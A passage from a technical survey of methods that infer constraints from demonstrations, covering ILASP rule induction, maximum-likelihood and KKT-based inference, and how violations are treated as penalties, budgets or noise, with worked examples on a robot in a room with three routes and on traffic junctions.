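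By design, the agent can't choose an action the rules forbid, so its violation rate must be zero if the rules cover every real violation. The zeros confirm that the rules used in this test were complete for these two junctions. Rules learned from fewer recordings could miss some violations, and the agent could then commit them.

The agent with only inferred pairs had far less information. The likelihood step adds one pair per round, so after ten rounds it would have forbidden about ten pairs, plus any that led into dead ends, while the thirteen induced rules forbid 196. The small improvement from 0.32 to 0.25 is what one would expect from such a short list, and it is little evidence of how well the likelihood step would do with more rounds.

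The likelihood step could also have used broader candidates than the individual pairs to which Baert restricted it. Scobee and Sastry's original algorithm can forbid a whole feature at once, so a single round could have forbidden all 160 off-road pairs if the observer had supplied "off the road" as a feature. The experiment is good evidence that an agent benefits from generalised constraints, but it doesn't compare ILASP with a statistical method that has the same vocabulary.

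All the agents received a penalty of 10 for each violation and another for their distance from the goal. The plain Q-learning agent could therefore discover the rules by breaking them, which explains why its violation rate was so much lower after training. An agent learning in real traffic would receive no such penalties for violations unless somebody already knew the rules, so constraints inferred from recordings would be most valuable there.

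### Moving the rules to another map

For the transfer test, Baert built a larger map that combines features of the two junctions. One agent received the rules from the junction with lights, another received those from the priority junction, and a third received both sets.

| Agent | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 0.220 | 0.024 |
| Rules from the junction with lights | 0.018 | 0 |
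| Rules from the priority junction | 0.004 | 0 |
| Both sets of rules | 0 | 0 |

Even a partial set of rules greatly reduced the violations. The agent with only the priority rules had no rule about red lights, but it still learned much faster than plain Q-learning and broke fewer rules in training than the agent with only the lights rules. Both sets include a ban on driving off the road, which probably accounts for much of the benefit. After training, neither agent broke any rules, since each could learn its missing rules from the penalty.

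The rules carry over word for word, but Baert had to redefine the predicates by hand to match the new positions of the roads and junctions. Two of the four approaches in `beforeJunction` now point to an off-road corner of the map, apparently because the new junction lacks those approaches.

Some of the learned rules describe the original map more than traffic law. The rule `:- go(west).` is correct at the priority junction because all its roads are one-way and none leads west. At the junction with lights, cars may legally drive west, so an agent that took this rule there could never reach a destination in that direction. It would still commit no violations. A reader can spot this rule and delete it before the transfer, which is harder with a learned cost function.

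### The cost of induction

ILASP accounted for most of the running time, especially over many rounds. Baert's chart of running times covers up to ten rounds, and its scale reaches 30,000 seconds (more than eight hours) for a model with 250 state-action pairs. The new agents learned faster with the rules, but after counting the time spent inducing the rules, there was no overall saving over plain Q-learning.

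The delay would be easier to justify if many agents used the same rules, or if violations in training were dangerous. Larger environments are a more serious problem, because the likelihood step goes through every state and action, and ILASP has more possible rules to search.

Baert suggests estimating the visits from sampled runs of a simulated agent instead of calculating them for every pair. For ILASP, Baert also suggests describing each state from the agent's own point of view, which should keep the number of possible rules small. At the junction with lights, one rule using a predicate such as "the light ahead is red" could replace the four red-light rules.

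*Lifting Symmetry Breaking Constraints with Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) and *Efficient lifting of symmetry breaking constraints for complex combinatorial problems* (2022) use ILASP to learn constraints that remove equivalent solutions from combinatorial problems. Both papers also warn that the search depends on a well-chosen language bias. *ILCL* (2025) instead searches for temporal-logic constraints with a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of candidate formulas without fixing their structure in advance.

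### What people supplied by hand

Baert wrote the predicates, the language bias and the translation between states and logic by hand for each environment. For the junctions, this included defining what counts as a road and which cells lie before the junction. The method then learned which combinations of these concepts were forbidden. It inferred the rule of stopping at red lights without being given it, but in real traffic, finding the right concepts may be the hardest part of the problem.

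The 2023 abstract describes the method as extracting rules from "observed human trajectories", but SUMO's driving algorithms generated the traffic recordings, and every recorded run obeyed the rules. Because recorded pairs become positive examples, a single car running a red light would force ILASP to permit that action at that approach. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method would work on recordings of real drivers.

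Baert acknowledges most of these limits. The thesis concludes that the method suits simple environments with a finite number of states, known transition probabilities and a reliable translation into predicates. Baert also proposes switching the likelihood step to maximum causal entropy so that it can handle chance outcomes.

### A version for continuous states

*Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, a short workshop paper by Baert, Leroux and Simoens, keeps the division of labour between statistics and logic but uses neural networks for both. It again assumes a model of the unconstrained environment but doesn't require a finite list of states.

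To find negative examples, they trained one network to compress and then reconstruct the states in the recordings. Such a network reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. They also trained an agent to pursue the reward without any constraints. If this agent visits a state that the network reconstructs badly, the state is probably valuable but off-limits, since the observed agent had a reason to go there and didn't.

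A second network learns to separate these states from the recorded ones. Its first layer compares combinations of the state's numerical values with thresholds, its second layer joins the comparisons with "and", and its third joins the results with "or". A person can read the trained network as a logical formula.

In the test, a simulated agent had to cross a square from the bottom left to the top right, with part of the square closed off. The network learned this rule for the forbidden region:

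`x < 10.9 and y > 7.6`

The overlap between this region and the true one was 0.86, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The network learned the two thresholds without a handwritten list of predicates or possible rules. But each state consisted of just two coordinates with clear meanings, so the test doesn't show whether the rules would stay readable for a robot with as many state variables as the simulated ant.

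## How to learn a prohibition when no violation is seen

A recording of a well-behaved agent contains only actions the agent is willing to take. On their own, three runs along R3 show that the robot may cross tile c, but not whether it may cross a or b. An observer must add an assumption to infer a ban on either tile, and constraint inference methods differ largely in which assumption they add.

Muggleton (1996), in *Learning from Positive Data*, explains the difficulty through Gold's 1967 result that grammatical sentences alone are not enough for a learner to identify a grammar exactly, even within the simple class of regular grammars. Any list of sentences fits the hypothesis that every string of words is a sentence, which is short but permits everything. The list also fits the hypothesis that only the strings on it are sentences, which permits as little as possible but is as long as the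 list. For the robot, the corresponding hypotheses are that it has no prohibitions and that it may do only what it has already done.

### Unseen means forbidden

An observer can extend ILP's *closed-world assumption* from background facts to behaviour by treating every state-action pair missing from the recordings as a negative example. Muggleton notes that earlier ILP techniques for learning from positive examples alone made much the same assumption, that the examples were complete in some form.

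In the room with three routes, this works well. Tiles a and b become negative examples, c is positive, and the ban on red is the only short rule that fits. The observer needs no reward and no prediction of what an unconstrained robot would do. But suppose the room also has the seven-step route over a dry blue tile. The robot never steps on blue, so the blue tile becomes a negative example too, which the ban on red does not exclude. If the language bias allows "not", the shortest rule that excludes every negative example is `:- at(T), not grey(T).`, which bans every tile that isn't grey, including the harmless blue one.

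The more likely an action would be without a ban, the more its absence suggests one. With a and b closed, even a robot free to use the blue tile would rarely do so. The observer would need to see 95 runs without it before the chance of a free robot avoiding the tile every time fell below 1 per cent. It becomes reasonable to assume that unseen actions are banned when there are enough varied recordings, such as the 10,000 that Baert used to check the junction rules. With only three recordings, an action is usually missing because the observer has seen so little.

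### Labelled violations

Another option is to obtain real violations and have somebody label them. This requires no assumption about the agent's goal. Borys and Stepanova used such labels to teach Popper the rules for building towers. However, the label has to come from an accident or from a person who already recognises a violation.

A label on a whole run is also less informative than it looks. Suppose a run passes through ten different cells of a grid, and the first and last are known to be safe. If the run is labelled illegal, the observer learns only that at least one of the eight cells in between is forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) measures this with the *version space*, the set of hypotheses still consistent with the data. A grid of G cells has 2^G possible sets of forbidden cells, and the label on the ten-cell run eliminates at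 most one in 256 of them. If the illegal run differs from a safe one in a single cell, the label can eliminate half.

### Better-paid routes that the agent did not take

Chou, Berenson and Ozay avoid the need for labels by assuming that the agent's recorded runs are both legal and optimal. Any run that would have earned more must then be illegal, because otherwise the agent would have taken it. An observer who knows the reward, the effects of each action and any constraints that are already public can therefore generate examples of violations without anyone committing them.

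When positions vary continuously, there are infinitely many better-paid runs, so the method takes a sample using a technique called *hit-and-run*. It starts from one better-paid run, picks a random direction in which to alter it, moves a random distance without leaving the set of better-paid runs, and repeats. It then looks for a map of forbidden cells that is consistent with everything. Each cell z has a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. In the room, the conditions are:

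`O(c) = 0, because the robot crossed c`

`O(a) ≥ 1, because R1 would have earned more`

`O(b) ≥ 1, because R2 would have earned more`

The only solution forbids a and b. A higher-reward route over two unfamiliar tiles, d and e, would give the weaker condition O(d) + O(e) ≥ 1. The seven-step route over blue earns less than R3, so it gives no condition. Blue therefore stays undecided, a category that the closed-world assumption doesn't have.

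To find out which cells are certainly forbidden, the method declares one cell safe and checks whether any consistent map remains. If none does, the cell must be forbidden. Chou and colleagues tested how far this narrows the possibilities in a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, where an agent had to take the shortest legal path between various starts and goals. The table shows how many of the 33.5 million possible maps were still consistent with the data:

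| Evidence used | 1 recording | 2 recordings | 3 recordings | 4 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Recorded runs and better-paid runs | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

After four recordings, the agent had not visited eight of the cells. The higher-reward runs prove that six of these are forbidden and that at least one of the other two is. No further recording in this grid could settle those two cells, because every higher-reward path that crosses one also crosses the other. The closed-world answer, which forbids all eight, is one of the three surviving maps and will always remain one, because neither a legal run nor a higher-reward one can show that an unvisited cell is safe.

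Chou and colleagues also proved a limit on what this kind of evidence can establish. To prove that a particular state is forbidden, the observer needs a higher-reward run in which that state is the only one that might be forbidden. No such run exists for a state deep inside a forbidden region, because an agent that moves a limited distance per step would have to pass through other forbidden states to get there. The method can therefore prove at most an outer shell, one step thick. If a robot moves up to one foot per step, only the outermost foot of an obstacle is provable, and for continuous motion only the boundary is. The shell is enough to keep out a second robot that moves like the first, but a robot with a longer stride could jump over it.

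The shell itself may have gaps. When the agent is minimising distance, its paths provide little evidence about a long straight wall, because no shorter path enters the wall at just one point. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, a 2019 follow-up by the same three researchers, handles ambiguous evidence the same way as the original paper. It alters short segments of a recorded run instead of the whole run, so that fewer cells could explain why the altered path is prohibited.

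This reasoning assumes that the robot always takes the shortest legal route. A single recording of R3 then proves that a and b are forbidden, whereas the maximum entropy model gave that conclusion a probability of 0.74. Suppose instead that the robot can make mistakes, and its route may be up to 50 per cent longer than the best legal one. The best legal route must then have at least 2.67 steps, so R1, with two steps, must still be illegal, but R2, with three, may be legal. If the robot's route may be twice as long as the best legal one, R1 may be legal too, and the recordings no longer prove that anything is forbidden.

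Chou and colleagues used probabilities to handle this in a driving simulator experiment, where people steered around an obstacle and between trees. They treated any path with a cost below 90 per cent of the recorded path's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the assumed probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments. They had expected this because some of the labels would be wrong.

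### Synthetic violations for complex robots

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) extends this approach to robots whose mechanics the observer doesn't know. Its method, CF-KKT, first trains a network on the recorded runs to predict each next state. It then gets evidence about the constraint from two sources.

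One is the recorded run itself. An optimal agent that could still gain by moving a little further in some direction must be pressed against a limit. The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* express this mathematically. Leaving out the terms for the robot's mechanics, they require:

`∇r = λ ∇c, with c ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0`

In these conditions, r is the reward and c is a function that is negative in permitted states, zero at the limit and positive beyond it. The multiplier λ can be above zero only where c is zero. The reward must therefore be flat away from the limit, and at the limit the direction of increasing reward points straight out of the permitted region. A single recorded point can therefore show both the limit's position and its orientation. CF-KKT trains the constraint network to satisfy a simplified version of these conditions, one step at a time.

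The other source is a set of synthetic violations:

1. Take a short stretch of a recorded run.
2. Change the agent's actions slightly at random.
3. Use the learned model to predict where the changed actions lead.
4. Add up the reward along the way, plus an estimate of what could still be earned from the final state.
5. If the total is higher than for the original actions, train the network to mark this stretch as forbidden.

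Step 4 matters because a change can bring a quick gain but leave the agent in a bad position. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a perfect agent and exact predictions, a stretch with a higher total must contain at least one violation. Otherwise the agent could have followed it, continued legally and earned more, so it would not have been perfect. The proof doesn't identify which steps were illegal. In practice the method raises the average score of the whole stretch, so some legal states are wrongly treated as partly responsible for the violation.

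If the form of the constraint is known, the KKT conditions alone can be enough to recover it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated half-cheetah that had to stay on one side of a line at −3, and recovered a value of −2.98 from one recorded run. For a simulated ant with the same limit, they recovered −2.05. They link the larger error to demonstrations that were further from satisfying the conditions, so the accuracy depends heavily on how close to optimal the observed agent is.

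Zhang and colleagues tested constraints of unknown shape in four simulated mazes. The overlap between the inferred and the true forbidden regions averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, a leading method that learns from stored data, and 0.379 for an adapted imitation method. The other two methods also had recordings that could contain violations. For every method, they marked the highest-scoring 15 per cent of each maze as forbidden, so the test measures whether a method puts the forbidden region in the right place, but not whether it forbids too much.

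CF-KKT and ICSDICE were also compared on five more complex simulated robots. Both had 50,000 recorded steps from a safe expert, and ICSDICE received another 200,000 steps from worse agents. Policies trained with CF-KKT's constraint broke the true one between 34.6 and 96.8 per cent less often than those trained with ICSDICE's. In one of the ant tasks, violations occurred in 2.8 steps per thousand with CF-KKT, compared with 87.5 with ICSDICE. So an observer can learn a constraint without real violations, at least in simulation, but the main method still requires a known reward.

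### Muggleton's trade between length and permissiveness

Muggleton's 1996 paper offers a way to choose between Gold's two extremes without a reward. It starts from the idea that a good rule should be short, but should also not permit much more than the examples show. Suppose cases occur with certain frequencies, and let g(H) be the share of them that hypothesis H permits. If H is true, the examples come only from the permitted cases, so each permitted case is 1/g(H) times as likely as it would otherwise be. With m independent examples, this factor applies m times. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and dropping a constant gives a score:

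`score(H) = m ln(1/g(H)) − sz(H)`

The size sz(H) is the negative logarithm of the hypothesis's prior probability, so longer rules have lower prior probability. Muggleton's program, Progol4.2, measures size crudely as the number of atoms in a rule. A hypothesis that forbids any recorded case is ruled out.

Suppose the three routes in the room are equally common. A ban on red permits a third of them, and a ban on wet tiles permits two thirds. Each rule has a size of two atoms, and having no rule has a size of zero.

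| Hypothesis | Share permitted | Score after 1 run | Score after 2 runs | Score after 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban on wet tiles | 0.67 | −1.59 | −1.19 | −0.78 |
| Ban on red tiles | 0.33 | −0.90 | 0.20 | 1.30 |

After one run, the evidence is too weak to outweigh the size penalty for adding a rule, so the best hypothesis is that nothing is forbidden. From the second identical run onwards, the ban on red ranks first. Neither ILASP nor the greedy statistical algorithm changes its answer in this way as identical runs accumulate. A ban on red and separate bans on many red tiles have the same likelihood, but the size penalty favours the single rule.

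Muggleton proves that a learner using this score has a low expected error, meaning the share of cases that it misclassifies:

`positive examples only: at most (2.33 + 2 ln m) / m`

`positive and negative examples: at most (1.51 + 2 ln m) / m`

With 100 examples, these limits are 11.5 and 10.7 per cent, so negative examples hardly improve the guarantee. With three examples, both limits are above 100 per cent, so they guarantee nothing.

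The proof assumes that the true concept covers at most half of all cases. Muggleton considers this a mild restriction, because the complement of a larger concept covers less than half and could be learned instead. This does not help someone watching a well-behaved agent, because examples of the complement would be violations, which the observer never sees. The theorem therefore does not cover a prohibition that rules out only a few per cent of what an unconstrained agent would do.

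Muggleton also tested the program on classes of animals, a small English grammar and illegal positions in a chess endgame, with up to 1,280 training examples. The program was about as accurate when trained on positive examples alone as on a mixture of positive and negative ones. With only positive examples, it needed fewer examples for the animals and the grammar but more for chess. In the chess test, the positive examples were the illegal positions, so the program was learning a prohibition from violations, whereas the observer sees none.

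### The same measure as the maximum entropy likelihood

Muggleton's score and Scobee and Sastry's likelihood come from different traditions, but they measure the same thing. In the maximum entropy model, Φ is the probability that an unconstrained agent would break constraint C, so 1 − Φ is the share of its behaviour that C permits. This is Muggleton's g, with trajectories as the cases:

`P(D | C) = P(D | no constraint) × (1/g(C))^m, where g(C) = 1 − Φ`

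The first factor is the same for every constraint that permits the recordings. The rest is Muggleton's score without the penalty for size, because Scobee and Sastry give all constraints equal prior probability.

With a flat reward, meaning one that is equal for every route, g(C) is simply the number of permitted routes divided by the total number. The likelihood of three runs on R3 is then 1/27 with no constraint, 1/8 with a ban on a, and 1 with a ban on red. Starting from equal priors, the posteriors are:

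| Hypothesis | Flat reward | Known step costs |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Ban on tile a | 0.11 | 0.019 |
| Ban on red (a and b) | 0.86 | 0.980 |

Even an observer who knows nothing about the robot's goal has good reason to suspect a ban on red, with odds of about 6 to 1. Knowing that the robot prefers to take fewer steps raises the odds to about 50 to 1, because the routes through red are the ones it had most reason to take.

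Knowing the reward also helps the observer avoid inferring false bans. Suppose a and b are closed and the observer wonders whether blue is banned. With a flat reward, the seven-step route is as likely as R3, so its absence from three recordings raises the posterior probability of a ban on blue to 0.89, compared with 0.54 when the observer knows the penalty for each step. Without a known reward, any wasteful action the agent doesn't take looks forbidden. This problem is worse in a large environment, which has many more indirect routes than direct ones.

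Both methods need the frequencies of the unconstrained cases, which the recordings can't provide. Progol4.2 estimates these frequencies from its examples, so if half the examples in a chess task involve queens, half of the random cases it generates will too. This wouldn't work for the robot, because the three recordings contain only tile c. Every generated case would also be tile c, and a ban on red would appear to exclude nothing. An observer of a constrained agent therefore has to get the alternatives from another source, which is the nominal model.

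### When a reward can stand in for a constraint

The extra confidence depends on the assumed reward being correct. Suppose the robot has no prohibitions but likes tile c, and crossing it is worth 4 steps. The total reward for R3 is then 0 instead of −4, and the robot takes R3 on 84 per cent of its runs. The three recordings have a likelihood of 0.60, compared with 0.0007 for a robot that has neither a prohibition nor a liking. If the observer gives the liking the same prior probability as each of the other three hypotheses, the posterior probability of the ban on red drops from 0.98 to 0.62.

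More recordings of the same kind don't settle the matter, because the observer can always assume a stronger liking:

| Explanation | Likelihood of 3 runs on R3 | Likelihood of 30 runs on R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on red | 1 | 1 |
| Liking for c worth 4 steps | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Liking for c worth 10 steps | 0.999 | 0.99 |

The problem is general, and Liu and colleagues give it as the reason why methods of constraint inference usually treat the reward as known.

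Economists have the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares reward inference with a branch of econometrics that estimates people's preferences from their choices over time. The two fields independently arrived at closely related formulas for the probability of each choice, and in both, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

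How much it matters whether an agent is following a preference or a prohibition depends on what the observer wants to do with the answer. One of Rawat and Rust's examples is a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved its measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. If the aim is to recommend a familiar kind of route, it makes little difference whether drivers avoid a street because they dislike it or because they are not allowed to use it. Another example is a study that predicted how Danes would respond to lower taxes on new cars, although those taxes had hardly changed in the past. There the explanation matters a great deal, because the prediction is about conditions that nobody has observed. It also matters for the robot if somebody removes tile c and reroutes R3 over plain floor. A robot that liked c will then start to cross the red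 tiles, while one that obeys a ban on them will not.

### Several tasks with one constraint

A new task can help distinguish between explanations when more recordings of the old task can't. Suppose the robot must also travel from the desk to a charger, either in two steps across a red tile or in four steps across plain floor, and it takes the longer route. A robot banned from red tiles would always do this, but one that merely likes tile c would do it only 12 per cent of the time, because c isn't nearby. Including the new task lowers the likelihood of the preference for c from 0.60 to 0.07. In a direct comparison of the two explanations, the ban now has a probability of 0.93.

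Chou and colleagues built their method around this idea. Each task has its own start, goal and reward, but all the tasks share one unknown constraint, so the method searches for a single map consistent with the conditions from every task. They explain that earlier work had represented a shared constraint as a penalty in the reward. The observer then can't easily tell whether a movement was meant to avoid the penalty or to do better at the task itself, so the result is hard to apply to tasks with other rewards. They avoid this problem by assuming that the reward of each task is known. Liu and colleagues' survey also lists a 2023 method by Kim and colleagues that uses reward inference across several tasks in continuous environments.

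Some alternative explanations still fit after the task changes. A dislike of red tiles worth 6 steps would account for the robot's behaviour in both tasks almost as well as a ban, with a likelihood of 0.91. The observer can test this explanation with a task in which avoiding red requires a longer detour. If the detour to the charger took 14 steps instead of four, a robot with this dislike would nearly always cross the red tile. If the robot still went the long way round, the dislike would have to be worth more than about 12 steps to be a good explanation. Each longer detour the robot takes raises this minimum, but no finite number of tasks can show that it would avoid red however long the detour. Behaviour alone can therefore establish a constraint only up to some limit, and calling it a hard constraint goes beyond the evidence.

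A varied set of tasks also helps with the blue tile. In Yue and colleagues' analysis, the tile's cost stays at zero unless the robot avoids it in a task where crossing it would earn more reward.

### Choosing the next demonstration

If some tasks are much more informative than others, the observer should choose tasks deliberately. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, published in December 2025, does this by choosing where the demonstrator starts and finishes. The method models the constraint with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point.

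As the KKT conditions show, a demonstration reveals most at the points where it presses against the constraint. The method therefore draws several possible constraints from the model and, for each one, finds the point on its boundary where the model's uncertainty is greatest. It then places a start and a goal so that the shortest legal path between them should bend tightly around that point. After the demonstrator completes the task, the method updates the model and repeats. The start and goal belong on either side of the bulge if the boundary bulges outwards, and along a line pointing into the hollow if it curves inwards. Since the observer doesn't know the shape, the method tries both placements.

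The researchers, Qiu, Chiu and Chou, compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. The table shows the share of test points that each approach correctly classified as safe or unsafe:

| Simulated system | Constraint | Chosen tasks | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | First shape | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle | Second shape | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle | Third shape | 99.56% | 94.92% |
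| Quadcopter | Hourglass | 99.19% | 94.23% |

The differences are large relative to the number of errors, but they look small overall because most points lie far from any boundary, where both approaches do well. For the quadcopter, choosing the tasks reduced the share of misclassified points from 5.8 to 0.8 per cent. In the unicycle tests, most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles, where a robot is most likely to make a mistake.

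Unlike some earlier forms of active constraint learning, the method never requires the demonstrator to violate a constraint. It assumes that the demonstrator minimises a known measure of distance and finds a path that is at least locally optimal. An optimisation program met this requirement in the simulations, but a person might leave a wide margin around an obstacle, and the method could then place the obstacle's edge at the edge of the margin. It may also propose a forbidden start or goal, because it accepts points whose probability of being safe, according to the model, is only slightly above one half, and in one step even lower. A human demonstrator could refuse such a task, and the refusal would give the observer information that a completed run could not.

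## What happens when the observed agent breaks its own constraint

Suppose the observer of the room with three routes keeps recording until there are ten runs. The robot takes R3 on nine runs and R2 on one, so it crosses the red tile b once. A person watching would probably conclude that the robot usually avoids red. The methods described so far can't reach that conclusion if they treat every recorded run as legal.

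A ban on red gives R2 a probability of zero, so the combined likelihood of the ten runs is also zero, and adding more runs on R3 cannot raise it. Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm would discard red and b as candidates and forbid either tile a or wet tiles, which are equivalent constraints in this room. The resulting model predicts R2 on 73 per cent of runs, but the robot took it on 10 per cent.

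An exact rule learner such as ILASP goes wrong in a similar way. The run over b becomes a positive example, so ILASP rejects the red rule and learns the wet one. If somebody has also labelled b as a negative example, ILASP finds no solution, because no rule can both allow and forbid it. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) says that the original version of Popper may also return no program when the data contain errors.

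### A penalty in place of a ban

The statistical repair is to replace the ban with a penalty. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, give the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. Their method, MESC-IRL, keeps the known reward and subtracts a learned penalty for each feature that the agent seems to avoid. If w is the penalty for a red tile, the probability of R3 in the room is:

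`P(R3) = exp(−4) / [exp(−4) + exp(−2 − w) + exp(−3 − w)]`

As in Malik's method, each update compares the model's behaviour with the observed agent's and raises the penalty for a feature if the model uses it too often. The model crosses red on 91 per cent of runs with no penalty, 58 per cent with a penalty of 2 steps, and 16 per cent with a penalty of 4 steps. A penalty of about 4.5 steps matches the recorded rate of 10 per cent, so it is the most likely value. The ten recordings are about 1,900 times more probable under this penalty than under a ban on tile a alone.

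If all ten runs had taken R3, the recorded rate would be zero, which no finite penalty can match. The most likely penalty would then grow without limit, so a ban is the extreme case of a penalty.

One crossing in ten runs gives only a rough estimate of the penalty, with a standard 95 per cent likelihood interval of about 2.8 to 7.4 steps. The estimate also depends on how carefully we assume the robot chooses. If the scale β were 3 instead of 1, the most likely penalty would be only 2.7 steps, because a careful robot rarely crosses red by mistake, so a smaller penalty is enough to keep it to one crossing in ten.

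The estimated penalties also depend on which features the observer includes. If the observer includes "wet" as well as "red", the most likely penalty for red falls to 3.2 steps and the one for wet grows without limit, because the robot never crossed the wet tile. The recordings are only 3.7 times more probable under this pair of penalties than under the penalty for red alone, so they give little support to a separate ban on wet tiles.

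Glazier and colleagues also convert each penalty into a probability that the feature is constrained:

`ζ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ) / σ))`

Here σ measures how widely the rewards vary, with and without the learned penalties. A penalty equal to σ gives a probability ζ of 0.5, but a penalty of zero still gives 0.27, so it is safer to treat ζ as a score for ranking features than as a true probability.

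MESC-IRL was tested on the same kind of 9-by-9 grid that Scobee and Sastry used. With hard constraints and no randomness, it did better than their method when there were few demonstrations and about as well when there were more. The tests with soft constraints used random grids in which each action had a 10 per cent chance of failing. Both false and missed constraints became much rarer as the number of demonstrations grew.

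However, breaking a constraint in these tests always carried a penalty of 50, while a straight move carried a penalty of 4. An agent would choose to break a constraint only if doing so saved more than twelve straight moves, which a grid of this size rarely allows. Most violations in the demonstrations were therefore probably accidents, so the tests provide little evidence about agents that break a rule because the benefit outweighs the penalty.

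People may not trade rules against goals at a fixed rate. Glazier and colleagues discuss the *compromise effect*, in which people prefer a middling option to both the one that is best for the goal and the one that is best for the rule. They prove that no fixed weighting of a goal-seeking policy and a rule-following one can reproduce some of these choices, but a psychological model in which attention shifts between the goal and the rule can reproduce them. Their experiments used only simulated agents, so it is still unknown whether this model describes real rule-breaking.

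### A budget for violations

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) treats a soft constraint as a limit on the average across runs. In the paper's example, the limit is 3 units of energy, so one run may use 5 units if others use little enough to keep the average at or below 3.

Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its average cost within the budget, and add it to a list.
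2. Change the cost function so that the policies on the list become as costly as possible, while the observed agent's average cost stays within the budget.

If a policy earns more reward than the observed agent, the second step raises its cost above the limit, so the next round has to find a different policy. Gaurav and colleagues prove that this process ends with a policy that behaves like the observed agent's, provided that only one policy earns the observed agent's reward. Their practical version raises the average cost of the listed policies instead of the lowest cost, which is easier to compute but loses the guarantee.

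The method needs no separate treatment for violations, because a run over b adds to the robot's average cost. With a budget of 0.1 per run and a cost of 1 for crossing b, one crossing in ten runs uses the budget exactly. But R1 saves twice as many steps as R2, so a robot that planned perfectly would use its budget on R1 unless crossing a had a cost of more than 2. The method would therefore infer from one run that a is more than twice as objectionable as b. Gaurav and colleagues expect this kind of error. They suggest that if the demonstrations are not optimal, the method will probably learn a different constraint that makes them optimal.

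In four small simulated tasks, the mean squared error of the learned constraint ranged from 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Malik's method. Gaurav and colleagues also tested grids with slippery floors and found that a little randomness in the demonstrations improved the learned constraint, while a lot made it worse.

A penalty and a budget can fit the same ten runs but lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. If building work stretches R3 to ten steps, a robot with a penalty of 4.5 will cross red on 98 per cent of its runs, because the steps saved by the shortcut now outweigh the penalty, while a robot with a budget of one crossing in ten runs will still cross red on no more than a tenth. An observer who wants to reuse the constraint has to decide which of these the original robot would do, and can't tell from the ten recordings.

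### A cost for each example left unexplained

The logical repair lets a rule get some examples wrong at a cost. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, give each example a penalty, and ILASP looks for the hypothesis with the lowest score:

`score(H) = length of H + penalties of the examples that H gets wrong`

A hypothesis must fit every example that has an infinite penalty. If the same example occurs twice, a hypothesis that doesn't fit it incurs the penalty twice.

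Suppose the observer gives a rule a penalty of 2 for each recorded run it forbids and 5 for each negative example it allows. The red rule and the wet rule each have length 2.

| Hypothesis | Recorded runs forbidden | Score if a and b are negatives | Score if only a is a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| `:- at(T), red(T).` | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| `:- at(T), wet(T).` | 0 | 7 | 2 |

With both tiles as negatives, ILASP learns the red rule despite the violation. But in Baert's combined method, the likelihood step labels a tile as negative only if it appears in no recording. The single crossing of b therefore removes b from the negatives, and ILASP learns the wet rule instead. Another thousand runs on R3 would not change this, since both rules allow tile c. Although ILASP tolerates errors, one violation changes the learned rule here because the likelihood step has no tolerance for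 them.

An observer could avoid this by labelling b as a negative when the robot uses it much less than the model predicts. If a is closed and b is free, the model predicts about seven crossings of b in ten runs, and the chance of seeing at most one is about 1 in 18,000. The strength of this evidence could also determine the penalty for b. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses ILASP's penalties similarly, so the learner can give up low-confidence examples in exchange for a simpler hypothesis.

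The score also counts violations regardless of the number of runs, so three crossings in a thousand runs would have the same effect as three in ten. When both tiles are negatives, the red rule scores 4 after one crossing of b, 6 after two and 8 after three, at which point the wet rule has the lower (better) score. The statistical penalty handles this better, since it would be 3.2 steps for three crossings in ten runs and 8.1 for three in a thousand. ILASP's score is fixed, but Law and colleagues have since developed a system that lets users define their own, which could include the share of runs with violations.

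### How well noisy rule learning works

Law and colleagues tested the noisy version of ILASP by mislabelling some of its examples. One task was to learn which graphs contain a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, ILASP still classified well over 90 per cent of new graphs correctly, given enough examples. It did about as well at learning travel preferences with 20 per cent of the comparisons wrong. With 40 per cent wrong, its accuracy fell to just under 80 per cent.

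These errors were random, whereas an agent's violations are likely to follow a pattern. Drivers speed when they are late and the road is clear, so the errors are concentrated in the situations where the rule matters most. A rule learner could mistake this pattern for part of the rule. Under the maximum entropy model, violations are at least more probable when they earn more reward.

A score that treats rare violations as noise can also treat rare but important examples as noise. In one task, ILASP had to use video data to learn when two people start or stop meeting. Only 22 of the 24,530 examples contained a change in who was meeting, so Law and colleagues gave each of these a penalty of 100. They explain that with equal penalties, ILASP would probably have treated the changes as noise and learned no rules. Setting penalties this way requires the observer to know which examples are important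 before the learning starts.

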